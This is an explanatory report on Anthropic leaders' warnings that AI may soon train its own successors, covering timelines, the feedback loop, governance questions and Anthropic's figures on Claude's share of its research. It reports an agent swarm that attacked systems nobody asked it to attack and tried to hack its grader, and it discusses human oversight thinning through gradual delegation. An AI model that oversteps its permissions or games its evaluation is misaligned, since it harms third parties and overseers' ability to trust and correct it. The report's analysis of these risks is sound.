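# Anthropic leaders' warnings about AI systems training their successors

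## What would it mean for an AI to train its successor?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. No system can yet do this from start to finish, but AI companies now use their existing models for much of the work of building new ones. Since late 2025, the leaders of one such company, Anthropic, have warned that AI could soon take over the remaining human steps and that society will have to decide whether to let that happen. One of their estimates places that decision between 2027 and 2030.

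Anthropic, founded in 2021, makes the Claude family of AI models. Three of its co-founders have issued most of the warnings: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and a physicist by training; and Jack Clark, the Head of Public Benefit. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a short biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists his earlier jobs as technology journalist and policy director of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Clark leads the Anthropic Institute, a group of engineers, economists and social scientists inside the company. Anthropic says the institute's task is to tell the outside world what the company learns from building AI systems.

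The Institute's fullest treatment of the subject is *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro. They define recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They write that Anthropic hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, but that it could happen before most institutions are ready.

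Clark and Favaro have in mind something like an engineering department without human engineers, in which one version of Claude builds a separate, newer Claude. The word "self-improvement" can mislead here because it suggests a program rewriting itself while it runs.

### How people make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. In the first long stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In post-training, developers shape the result with worked examples, ratings of its answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces behaviour that scores highly.

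That is the textbook order, and real development is messier. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work by activity, listing more than sixty tasks under six headings. (O*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks; "AI R&D" is the engineering and research that produce a new model.) Epoch AI considered sorting by training stage but decided against it, partly because jobs like writing experiment code turn up at every stage. OpenAI has since used the list on its own staff's work and gives the headings as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

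Suppose a researcher suspects that more worked proofs in the training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide that this idea deserves a trial ahead of many others. Someone then has to design a test, usually on a small model because a full training run ties up a huge number of chips. People write the code, collect the proofs, and watch the experiment for crashes. They read the results and work out whether the gain is real or due to chance. If it is real, they add the new data to the main training run, then test the finished model's abilities and safety before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that a failure at any one of these steps can hold up everything else.

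Coding was the first part of AI research where an AI could take a person's place. In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected coding to be automated first. Developers now hand whole programming jobs to agents, which are AI models that take actions, such as running code, over many steps rather than only answering questions.

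AI next began to help run experiments. Early in 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, thought AI could help monitor and fix training runs but found limited data on how well. By August, OpenAI had recorded notable growth in its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs and provide technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell over the year and one team stopped holding them.

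Analysis is partly there too. AI systems already draw the charts and pick out patterns across many runs, as Chan and colleagues describe.

People still choose what to work on, though there are signs that this is changing. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts. But picking the better of two written ideas is much easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on next year. Anthropic reports that at Claude's present level, people still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. OpenAI states directly that its staff set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning also makes up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce there, but this is weaker evidence because a decision takes few words whoever makes it.

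### Helping, leading, and working alone

Much public argument about AI building AI goes wrong because the word "automation" is too broad. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. That definition includes autocomplete in a code editor and would also include a laboratory with no staff. Observers can look at the same facts and disagree about what they mean. CSET found that some see the present use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

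The scale Epoch AI attached to its task list helps with this problem. It runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Only the upper steps matter for the debate, and they can be grouped into three situations.

In the first, AI helps. The researcher with the theory about proofs plans the experiment, asks a model for pieces of code, checks them and combines them. Epoch AI separates a weaker form of this, in which the AI "assists", from a stronger one, in which it "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close direction. In both, a person makes the decisions along the way.

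In the second, AI leads under supervision. The researcher makes a single request, to find out whether more proofs would help, and leaves the agent to work. The agent designs the test, writes and runs the code, fixes what breaks and reports the result. The researcher may correct the agent along the way and has to approve what it produces. Anthropic says that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development in this sense.

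In the third, no person is involved, even to request or approve the work. An AI notices that the current model is weak at mathematics, decides that this matters more than its other weaknesses, tests a fix and puts it into the next model's training.

An AI can be at different points on the scale for different tasks, so it makes little sense to assign a whole company to one situation. An AI could monitor a training run overnight without help and still be very bad at deciding whether the run was worth starting. Full recursive self-improvement requires the third situation at every step of making a model.

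Many of the striking numbers don't distinguish between these situations. The share of code written by AI, for example, doesn't show who chose the problems. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a sceptical article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticises Anthropic on this point. It argues that an agent answering engineers' requests is very far from a system that organises, directs and evaluates the whole effort, and that talk of self-improvement conflates the two.

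The complaint is a fair criticism of much of the public discussion, but less so of Anthropic, whose staff draw the distinction. In September 2026, the company published new measurements (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*), the first of which tracked how much of its AI R&D was done by AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that one worry behind the measurements is that AI could slide from collaborating to leading, and make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

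The boundary between the second and third situations is also less sharp than it looks on the scale. Supervision takes time, and a person who approves an agent's work without being able to read it all is still formally supervising. Anthropic has already found that code review by its engineers has become a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

### The feedback loop

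AI research differs from, say, AI-assisted accounting because its product feeds back into the process. A better AI model can help make the next model, which can then help more with the one after that. Chan and colleagues explain that this could be powerful because a company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allow, around the clock and much faster than people work.

Whether such a loop speeds up, holds steady or fades depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose a company needs 12 months to make a model, and each new model cuts the time for the next by a third. The waits are then 12 months, 8, a little over 5, about 3.5 and so on, and even an endless series of models would take only 36 months in total. In practice, the time needed to run the chips would prevent this. Now suppose each model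 is also one and a half times as hard to improve on as the last, because the easy ideas have been used. Two-thirds times one and a half is one, so the effects cancel and a new model arrives every 12 months. People who expect an explosion and people who expect steady progress can agree that the loop exists and disagree only about the relative size of the two effects.

The human steps matter a great deal here, and a rule from computing shows why. Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organisation, holds that the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits the pace of the whole. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

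speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the total speedup is only about fivefold. Even if AI does that 90% instantly, the speedup can't exceed tenfold, because people still do the remaining 10% at their old speed. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. At 100%, human speed is no longer a limit, and Anthropic expects progress to depend then on the supply of computing power and how efficiently the systems use it. The gap between "nearly all" and "all" gets so much attention because closing it would greatly change what sets the pace, even though AI would be doing only slightly more of the work.

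The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but the list may change. For example, Epoch AI notes that human researchers need memos summarising key findings, while AI systems with other ways of communicating might not. Some of the tasks left to humans could therefore disappear without any AI learning to do them. Other limits would remain. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize and one of the doubters quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, points to shortages of data and computing power, both of which experiments need however capable the researcher is. Chan and colleagues agree that computing power is a limit and add the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations, but they still think at least some speed-up is plausible.

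The loop can start before AI is fully autonomous. METR, an independent non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving faster than before, mainly because AI was helping researchers.

### From Good's machine to a company goal

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described how machines might design their own successors. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* considers a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine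 would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, Good wrote in a passage reproduced in a book excerpt on Bookmate, provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good assumed a machine better than people at everything, but today's version of the argument needs only one capable enough at AI research. That might come well before a machine that can run a hospital or write a decent novel. However, Good was too confident that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His premise leads to a better machine, but an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, which depends on the race described above.

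For decades, mostly theorists discussed the idea. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it a central concern of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems' aims and behaviour match what their developers and users intend. Companies now give timelines for it. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and says it has met that goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated researcher was a few years away. The Japanese company Sakana AI has opened a laboratory devoted to self-improving AI. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other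 to automate AI research.

As OpenAI describes it, its 2028 researcher belongs to the second situation because it would work under human supervision. OpenAI treats the third situation separately. It says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that its reasons for automating research don't settle whether to pursue a rapid version at all.

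## What have Anthropic's leaders warned, and what decision do they say is coming?

In December 2025, at the start of Anthropic's run of warnings, Kaplan also publicly raised the question of whether to pursue full recursive self-improvement at all. In an interview for The Guardian's *Ultimate risk: AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control*, printed on 2 December, he said that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, and that the choice could come as early as 2027. He called it "the biggest decision" and urged governments and society to engage with it.

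Kaplan described a process in which people build an AI about as clever as they are, or a bit cleverer. That AI makes a much cleverer one, then gets its help to make one cleverer still. The people who started this might find everything safe each time they checked and still have no idea where it would end. Kaplan was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests up to roughly human-level intelligence, but worried about systems beyond it. He called letting AI train itself the "ultimate risk" because people would be giving up control of the process just as AI passed that level.

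If letting AI systems train their successors went well, Kaplan expected faster biomedical research, better health and cybersecurity, higher productivity and more free time. He also saw two risks. People could lose control of the AIs, no longer knowing what they were doing or whether they would leave people in charge of their own lives. Or someone could grab power using obedient AIs that were better than any human scientist. Such misuse is possible even if alignment works perfectly, so solving alignment wouldn't by itself make it safe to let AIs train their successors.

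Kaplan gave no probability for any of this. His deadline also depends on an unstated forecast that AI will be able to do research on its own by 2030. If it can't, the choice won't have come up by then.

### From a choice to a forecast

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, Amodei argued that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so was already speeding up work on the next generation of models. He wrote that this loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next, which would fall between January 2027 and January 2028.

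By writing "may be only," Amodei indicates how soon the event could come but not how late. In the same passage he gives rough odds, a "decent chance" within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within a few, but they are for what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. A model might build its successor without being that good at everything, so the odds don't apply to that event. He also calls his sense of the pace an intuition, based on five years of watching progress from inside Anthropic and on a view of the models due in the next few months, which outsiders couldn't check.

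Clark (2026) was far more exact. In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, published on 4 May 2026, he put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028. He didn't expect it in 2026 and, if pressed, gave a 30% chance for 2027. By these estimates, if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, it has about a 43% chance of happening in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 points). He thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish sooner, as a proof of concept, because frontier models cost much more and take the work of many more people.

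His argument depends on how much of AI research is routine. Clark says most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again. AI already does that kind of engineering well, so it could improve itself without brilliant new ideas, though more slowly than with them. He held back from predicting 2027 because some research does seem to need unorthodox ideas, and by that May he hadn't seen AI supply them in a major way. Although Clark and Amodei both work at Anthropic, Clark's case is easier to argue with than Amodei's intuition because he built it mainly from published papers and public products.

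Clark also wrote that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the current way of building AI probably has some fundamental deficiency, and people will have to invent something to get past it. He deserves credit for saying in advance what a miss would mean, which few forecasters do. But his inference is too quick, because a chip shortage could also delay the event, or governments could face the choice Kaplan describes and decide against it.

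Clark's forecast is hard to judge because he describes the event in more than one way. At the start of the newsletter, he describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and near the end, a frontier model able to train one. Three days later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described telling an AI to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that". If a model has the ability at the end of 2028 but the law forbids anyone to use it, the forecast would be correct as worded in the newsletter, but the Axios version would be harder to defend.

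Clark and Favaro's report for Anthropic, published on 4 June 2026, a month after the newsletter, doesn't include Clark's odds. A company may well be more hesitant than one of its founders to publish a percentage. The two date some smaller milestones, such as AI systems that in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. But on a timeline of how Anthropic works, they mark the stage at which Claude builds and trains models itself as "20XX?". In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark was firm that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, and he said he wanted lawmakers to understand the idea early.

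Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported doubts about the premise the next day. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, said the industry had long been divided on the question and cited Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who argues that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence. If LeCun is right, Kaplan's choice might not arise with today's technology. But LeCun's claim is about human intelligence in general, not skill at AI research. Clark's test is also relevant, since an uneventful 2028 would support LeCun's view.

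### Amodei's alarm in September

Also in June, Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of Anthropic's newest models, and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". By September he no longer described autonomy as the last of these risks to arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly and gave two reasons.

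One was the feedback loop in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at this work. He warned that the process, left unchecked, could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results, so developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In a review of Anthropic finished the following month, METR reached a similar view of why the company's models were improving faster.

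The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

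That range is the shortest that any of the three founders gave, and it is easy to misread. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) led with the near end, "as little as six months". The range is an estimate of when AI might reach a certain level of hacking ability, not of when an AI will build its successor. Catastrophe would also require the swarm to be misaligned and the defences to fail. The two reasons are still connected, because a faster loop leaves less time between a fairly harmless incident and a swarm that could do great harm.

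Amodei's wording had also changed by then. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, three months after Favaro and Clark had written that Anthropic was "not there yet". The statements don't conflict, because Favaro and Clark use the term only for the fully autonomous case, while Amodei uses it for the whole feedback loop, including the part where people still work alongside the AI. A reader who applied their definition to Amodei's statement would conclude that the event Clark had given a 60% chance of happening by 2028 was already under way. In November, Amodei (2026) was clearer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement.

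### Did the dates move?

| Speaker and date | Event | Date and confidence | Forecast or choice? | Did the date move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan in The Guardian, December 2025 | People decide whether AI may train itself | 2027 to 2030; no odds | Choice, with a forecast inside it | Starting point |
| Amodei, January 2026 | One generation of AI autonomously builds the next | As soon as January 2027 to January 2028; no odds | Forecast | Can't be compared with Kaplan's, which dates a choice |
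| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor without people | About 60% by the end of 2028; 30% for 2027 | Forecast | Somewhat later than Amodei's |
| Favaro and Clark for Anthropic, June 2026 | An AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | "20XX?"; possible, not inevitable | Both | No date given |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A misaligned swarm could take over the internet | March to September 2027; a worry, no odds | Forecast | A different event |

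Nobody in the table dates the same event twice, so the sequence from 2030 to 2028 to next year doesn't show Anthropic's leaders revising a forecast in either direction. Only Amodei's January statement and Clark's May statement are closely comparable, and they differ slightly or not at all. Amodei's range ends in January 2028, and Clark gave roughly a 30% chance of the event by about then, so the two agreed if Amodei's "may" meant something like three in ten.

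Amodei's description of the present did change. In January he said AI was substantially speeding up work at Anthropic, and by September he said it was driving drastically faster progress across the industry. He also drew a new practical conclusion, calling the growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). But he didn't update his January range then. When Anthropic published its measurements of AI's share of its research five days after the essay, Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that it was still unclear how close the company believed full recursive self-improvement was.

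### Who would decide?

Kaplan said that humanity would have to choose, but it has no procedure for doing so. The people nearest to the decision run the few companies able to train a frontier model, and one of those companies can't settle the matter by refusing. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train models without a prior guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

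As that remark suggests, a single company can make the choice for everyone by going ahead, so holding back works only if every company does it. Suppose five companies could build a self-improving system and each has an 80% chance of holding back in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about a third, so at least one will probably go ahead even though each is cautious. Real companies also watch one another, which likely makes matters worse, because the first to move gives the rest a reason to follow.

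Governments could change this by binding every company at once, and Anthropic's leaders want them involved. The Anthropic Institute's May research agenda raised the idea of a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which, according to Axios, would test how lab leaders, boards and governments make decisions. The proposal is sensible, and it suggests that nobody yet knows which of them would make the final decision. A month later, Favaro and Clark noted that any credible pause would require rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and "who adjudicates". They did not suggest who should adjudicate, but they wanted people outside the AI companies to take part in the deliberation.

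In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and to Amodei in particular. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection has force even if Amodei is sincere, because a company in the lead gives up less when everyone slows down together. Amodei agrees in principle that society must have a say, but he keeps some judgements for the company. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, which leaves Anthropic to decide when that point has come.

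### One decision or many small ones?

There may never be a point when someone is explicitly asked to decide. In Clark's newsletter, people hand work to AI without making one big decision. They delegate when they trust someone's skill and trust that person to work alone in line with their intentions. As models improve on both counts, engineers and researchers hand over larger and more important pieces of work. Favaro and Clark likewise open their report by saying that Anthropic is "delegating a growing share" of AI development to AI.

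The researcher from earlier, who wants more worked proofs in the training data, at first reviews every change the agent makes. The changes are nearly always good, so she starts to review only the large ones. Later a second agent screens those and sends her a weekly summary, which she stops reading closely after some months. Each step is reasonable given the record so far, and she could reverse any of them the next morning. By the end, an AI is choosing what goes into its successor's training, and she would struggle to say when she allowed it.

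Anthropic's own figures fit a gradual handover better than the single decision Kaplan describes. Huamani reported that Claude led none of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Humans still supervised the work Claude led, so the company hasn't crossed the line Kaplan had in mind. But that share combines many separate handovers, and probably none of them felt like the biggest decision humanity has faced. Favaro and Clark quote an employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. Handovers become harder to reverse as people lose practice at the work.

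Amdahl's law suggests that the pressure to keep automating won't ease off. Each time the share of work done by people halves, the maximum possible speed-up doubles, so the last few human steps are as tempting to remove as the earlier ones, at least until a shortage of chips limits the pace instead. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that keeps a slow human check can see how much the check slows it down and may suspect that a rival has dropped its own.

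Still, Kaplan's framing of this as a decision has some merit. Training a frontier model ties up a huge number of chips for a long time, and somebody with authority has to commit them. Somebody also has to decide to release the finished model, or to use it inside the company to work on the next one. At each of these points, a board or a regulator could ask how much of the work people had directed and understood, and could refuse to let it continue. Somebody would also have to decide to remove the last human approval, even if that approval had become a formality by then.

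None of these points is obviously the one that matters. The kind of decision Kaplan describes will exist only if people set a threshold in advance and agree who checks whether it has been crossed. Amodei's proposed speed limits are an attempt to do that by law. On this reading, 2027 to 2030 is more a deadline for setting the threshold than a date when someone will ask for a decision, and choosing the threshold is difficult. A rule that forbids only AI research with no human involvement would permit a laboratory where Claude leads 95% of the work and a few tired people approve it. A rule that applies earlier, for instance when AI begins to choose the direction of research, would catch the shift sooner, but someone would have to measure it from inside the company. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish their own figures regularly, using a public method, so that outsiders could at least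 see how fast AI's share of the work is rising.

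## How much of Anthropic's engineering and research does Claude do?

Anthropic published its own figures on AI's share of its engineering and research in June and September 2026. They indicate that Claude writes most of the company's code and can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. But in August it led only about a quarter of research and development, and people supervised all the work it led. The figures differ a lot in quality, and a Claude model did the grading for several of them.

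### The share of code

Anthropic reported in June that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, and both figures can be right because they cover different code. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which are often short-lived and never reach the company's products. The 80% figure covers only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, 82 trace to Claude, 8 come from tools that generate code automatically, and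 engineers type the other 10. Claude's share is then 82% of all lines, but 89% of the lines written by Claude or a person. Fortune reported more than 80%, while The Decoder, a technology news site, put "over 90%" in its headline.

The higher figure was already contentious. In mid-March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within six months. That didn't happen, and some critics were annoyed less by the miss than by what they saw as his refusal to admit it. A more charitable reading limits the prediction to Anthropic's own code, but even there the stricter count was "more than 80%" eight months after the deadline. On that reading, he was too early by some months, perhaps a year, which is a much smaller error than the one he made about the world's software, where adoption depends on thousands of companies that move more slowly than Anthropic.

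Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, judged the prediction by the code that people commit to the relevant repositories, that is, save to a project's permanent record. It also doubted that reaching 90% would mean very much. It guessed that engineers' productivity would grow less than twofold, even if they typed as much code as before and AI made the total ten times larger, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

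A reader of Redwood's post objected that the gain could be so small only if the quality of committed code had fallen a long way. The reader argued that good organisations still hold developers responsible for what they submit, so a gain below fourfold would be surprising. But well-written code can have little value. An engineer can ask Claude for a dashboard that would pass any review but that two colleagues open only once. Nobody would have spent three days building it by hand. Code like this raises Claude's share of the total without replacing work that people would have done, so the share is a poor guide to how much of the old workload Claude has taken over.

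### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged, on average, eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per person had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting snippets for engineers to paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. It rose from about 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

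If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. It is hard to believe that engineers now write more code themselves than they did then, when some say they have stopped writing it altogether. More likely, Claude's true share is well above 80%, and much of the other 20% is untraced Claude code or the output of other tools. This makes the leaders' 90% figure look more reasonable.

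It is much less certain how much extra work the extra code represents. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. AI also tends to write longer code. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing eight by the middle of that range, about 1.8, leaves a rise of about 4.4 times. That correction is shaky, because the comparison comes from only ten developers, who used much older models. Longer code also can't explain the jump between late 2025 and mid-2026, unless newer models became several times wordier within half a year.

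The average could also have risen because different people were contributing. It covers everyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months, so it would rise if occasional contributors dropped out. This is unlikely to be the main cause. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic itself published, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools.

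Some of the new code does jobs that people had put off for years. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the service through which other software uses Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of labour, because without Claude nobody would have spent that long on them.

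The surge in code isn't limited to companies that build AI. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded roughly one billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Most of the people making those commits aren't doing AI research. Code volume seems to rise sharply wherever people adopt coding agents, and it would have risen at Anthropic even if Claude were no help with the science. Anthropic's researchers reported smaller gains in their own output. The median respondent to a March survey reported about a fourfold increase, and the company thinks even that figure is somewhat high.

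### Does the code work?

Anthropic sorts the jobs employees give Claude Code into four tiers: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. An open-ended job has no clear specification, and the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of open-ended jobs, up 50 percentage points in six months.

One such task began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would have taken an estimated two to three days.

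The 76% comes from a Claude model that read the sessions and marked each one. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. An AI judge can grade a huge number of sessions, and if it makes the same mistakes every month, they affect the trend less than the success rate itself. But a Claude judge may be too likely to mark a session as a success when another Claude model confidently reports that it succeeded.

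The second problem, which a better judge wouldn't fix, is that people correct only the errors they notice. An engineer who has come to trust Claude reads its work less closely and corrects it less often, so its success rate rises even if the work is no better. Wilmers and colleagues give reason to take this seriously. They report that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as employees, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A fall in corrections could therefore mean that Claude is improving or that its supervisors are running out of time.

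Less checking could account for some of the rise but is unlikely to account for all of it, since 50 points in six months is a large increase and engineers notice when a crashed training job hasn't been fixed. OpenAI's results are weaker, though they come from different tasks and a different definition of success. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

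Code that works also has to be easy for the next engineer to understand and extend. To judge this, Anthropic relies on the opinions of its staff, who don't fully agree. Many think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude now also reviews every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic ran this review on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai.

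### Can Claude do research?

Writing code is only part of this work. Anthropic has also published three tests of research skill, which differ in how much of the thinking Claude has to do.

The narrowest measure is a speed test. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

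Speed-ups multiply, so Mythos Preview's 52-fold gain equals a little under three successive fourfold gains and doesn't mean the model is thirteen times as good as a person. A person could match it in roughly 11 to 23 hours if each fourfold gain took as long as the first. In practice it would take longer, and a person might never get there, because the easiest gains are found first. The size of the multiple also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs. The test does show progress between models well, since each one started with the same code. In under a year, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in half a day on this kind of task to far above it.

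A project on AI supervision left much more to Claude. It concerned an open problem in alignment: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may soon have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and a weak model can stand in for the people. Researchers score a method by how much of a performance gap it closes:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

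The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that got the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. In the example with a floor of 60, those results correspond to about 65 points and just over 79. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments themselves, ran them and shared findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or some $22 an hour.

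This is the best evidence that Claude can run a research project, and it also illustrates well what Claude still needed from people. The two people worked for a week and put in perhaps 80 hours between them, a tenth of the time the agents had. That difference matters little to a company that can buy agent hours at $22 each, but it matters when comparing skill. More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents may have found what worked in one small setting rather than a general method of supervision. This can easily happen when results are scored numerically, because an agent can keep trying variations until the score goes up.

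Anthropic says people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. But people also wrote the scoring rubric, which was a larger contribution than it sounds because much of the difficulty of research lies in turning a vague worry into something an experiment can settle. Once somebody has done that, and a computer can mark each attempt in minutes, the problem begins to resemble the speed contest.

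The remaining test deals with judgement on a small scale. Anthropic looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude worked on an open-ended question, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

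Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The comparison covered 129 moments, so chance alone could move either result by about eight percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments for this comparison when the researcher was about to waste time, so it showed researchers at their worst. The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, Claude would beat researchers more than half the time overall only if they were going wrong at over two-thirds of such moments. Researchers surely go wrong less often than that, because otherwise little research would get done.

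So Mythos Preview didn't have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but it could still be useful to them. A researcher who asks it for a second opinion at every step, and can recognise a good one, would avoid some detours without giving up her own best ideas. However, the test used hindsight to separate researchers' good moments from their bad ones, which a researcher can't do in the middle of a project.

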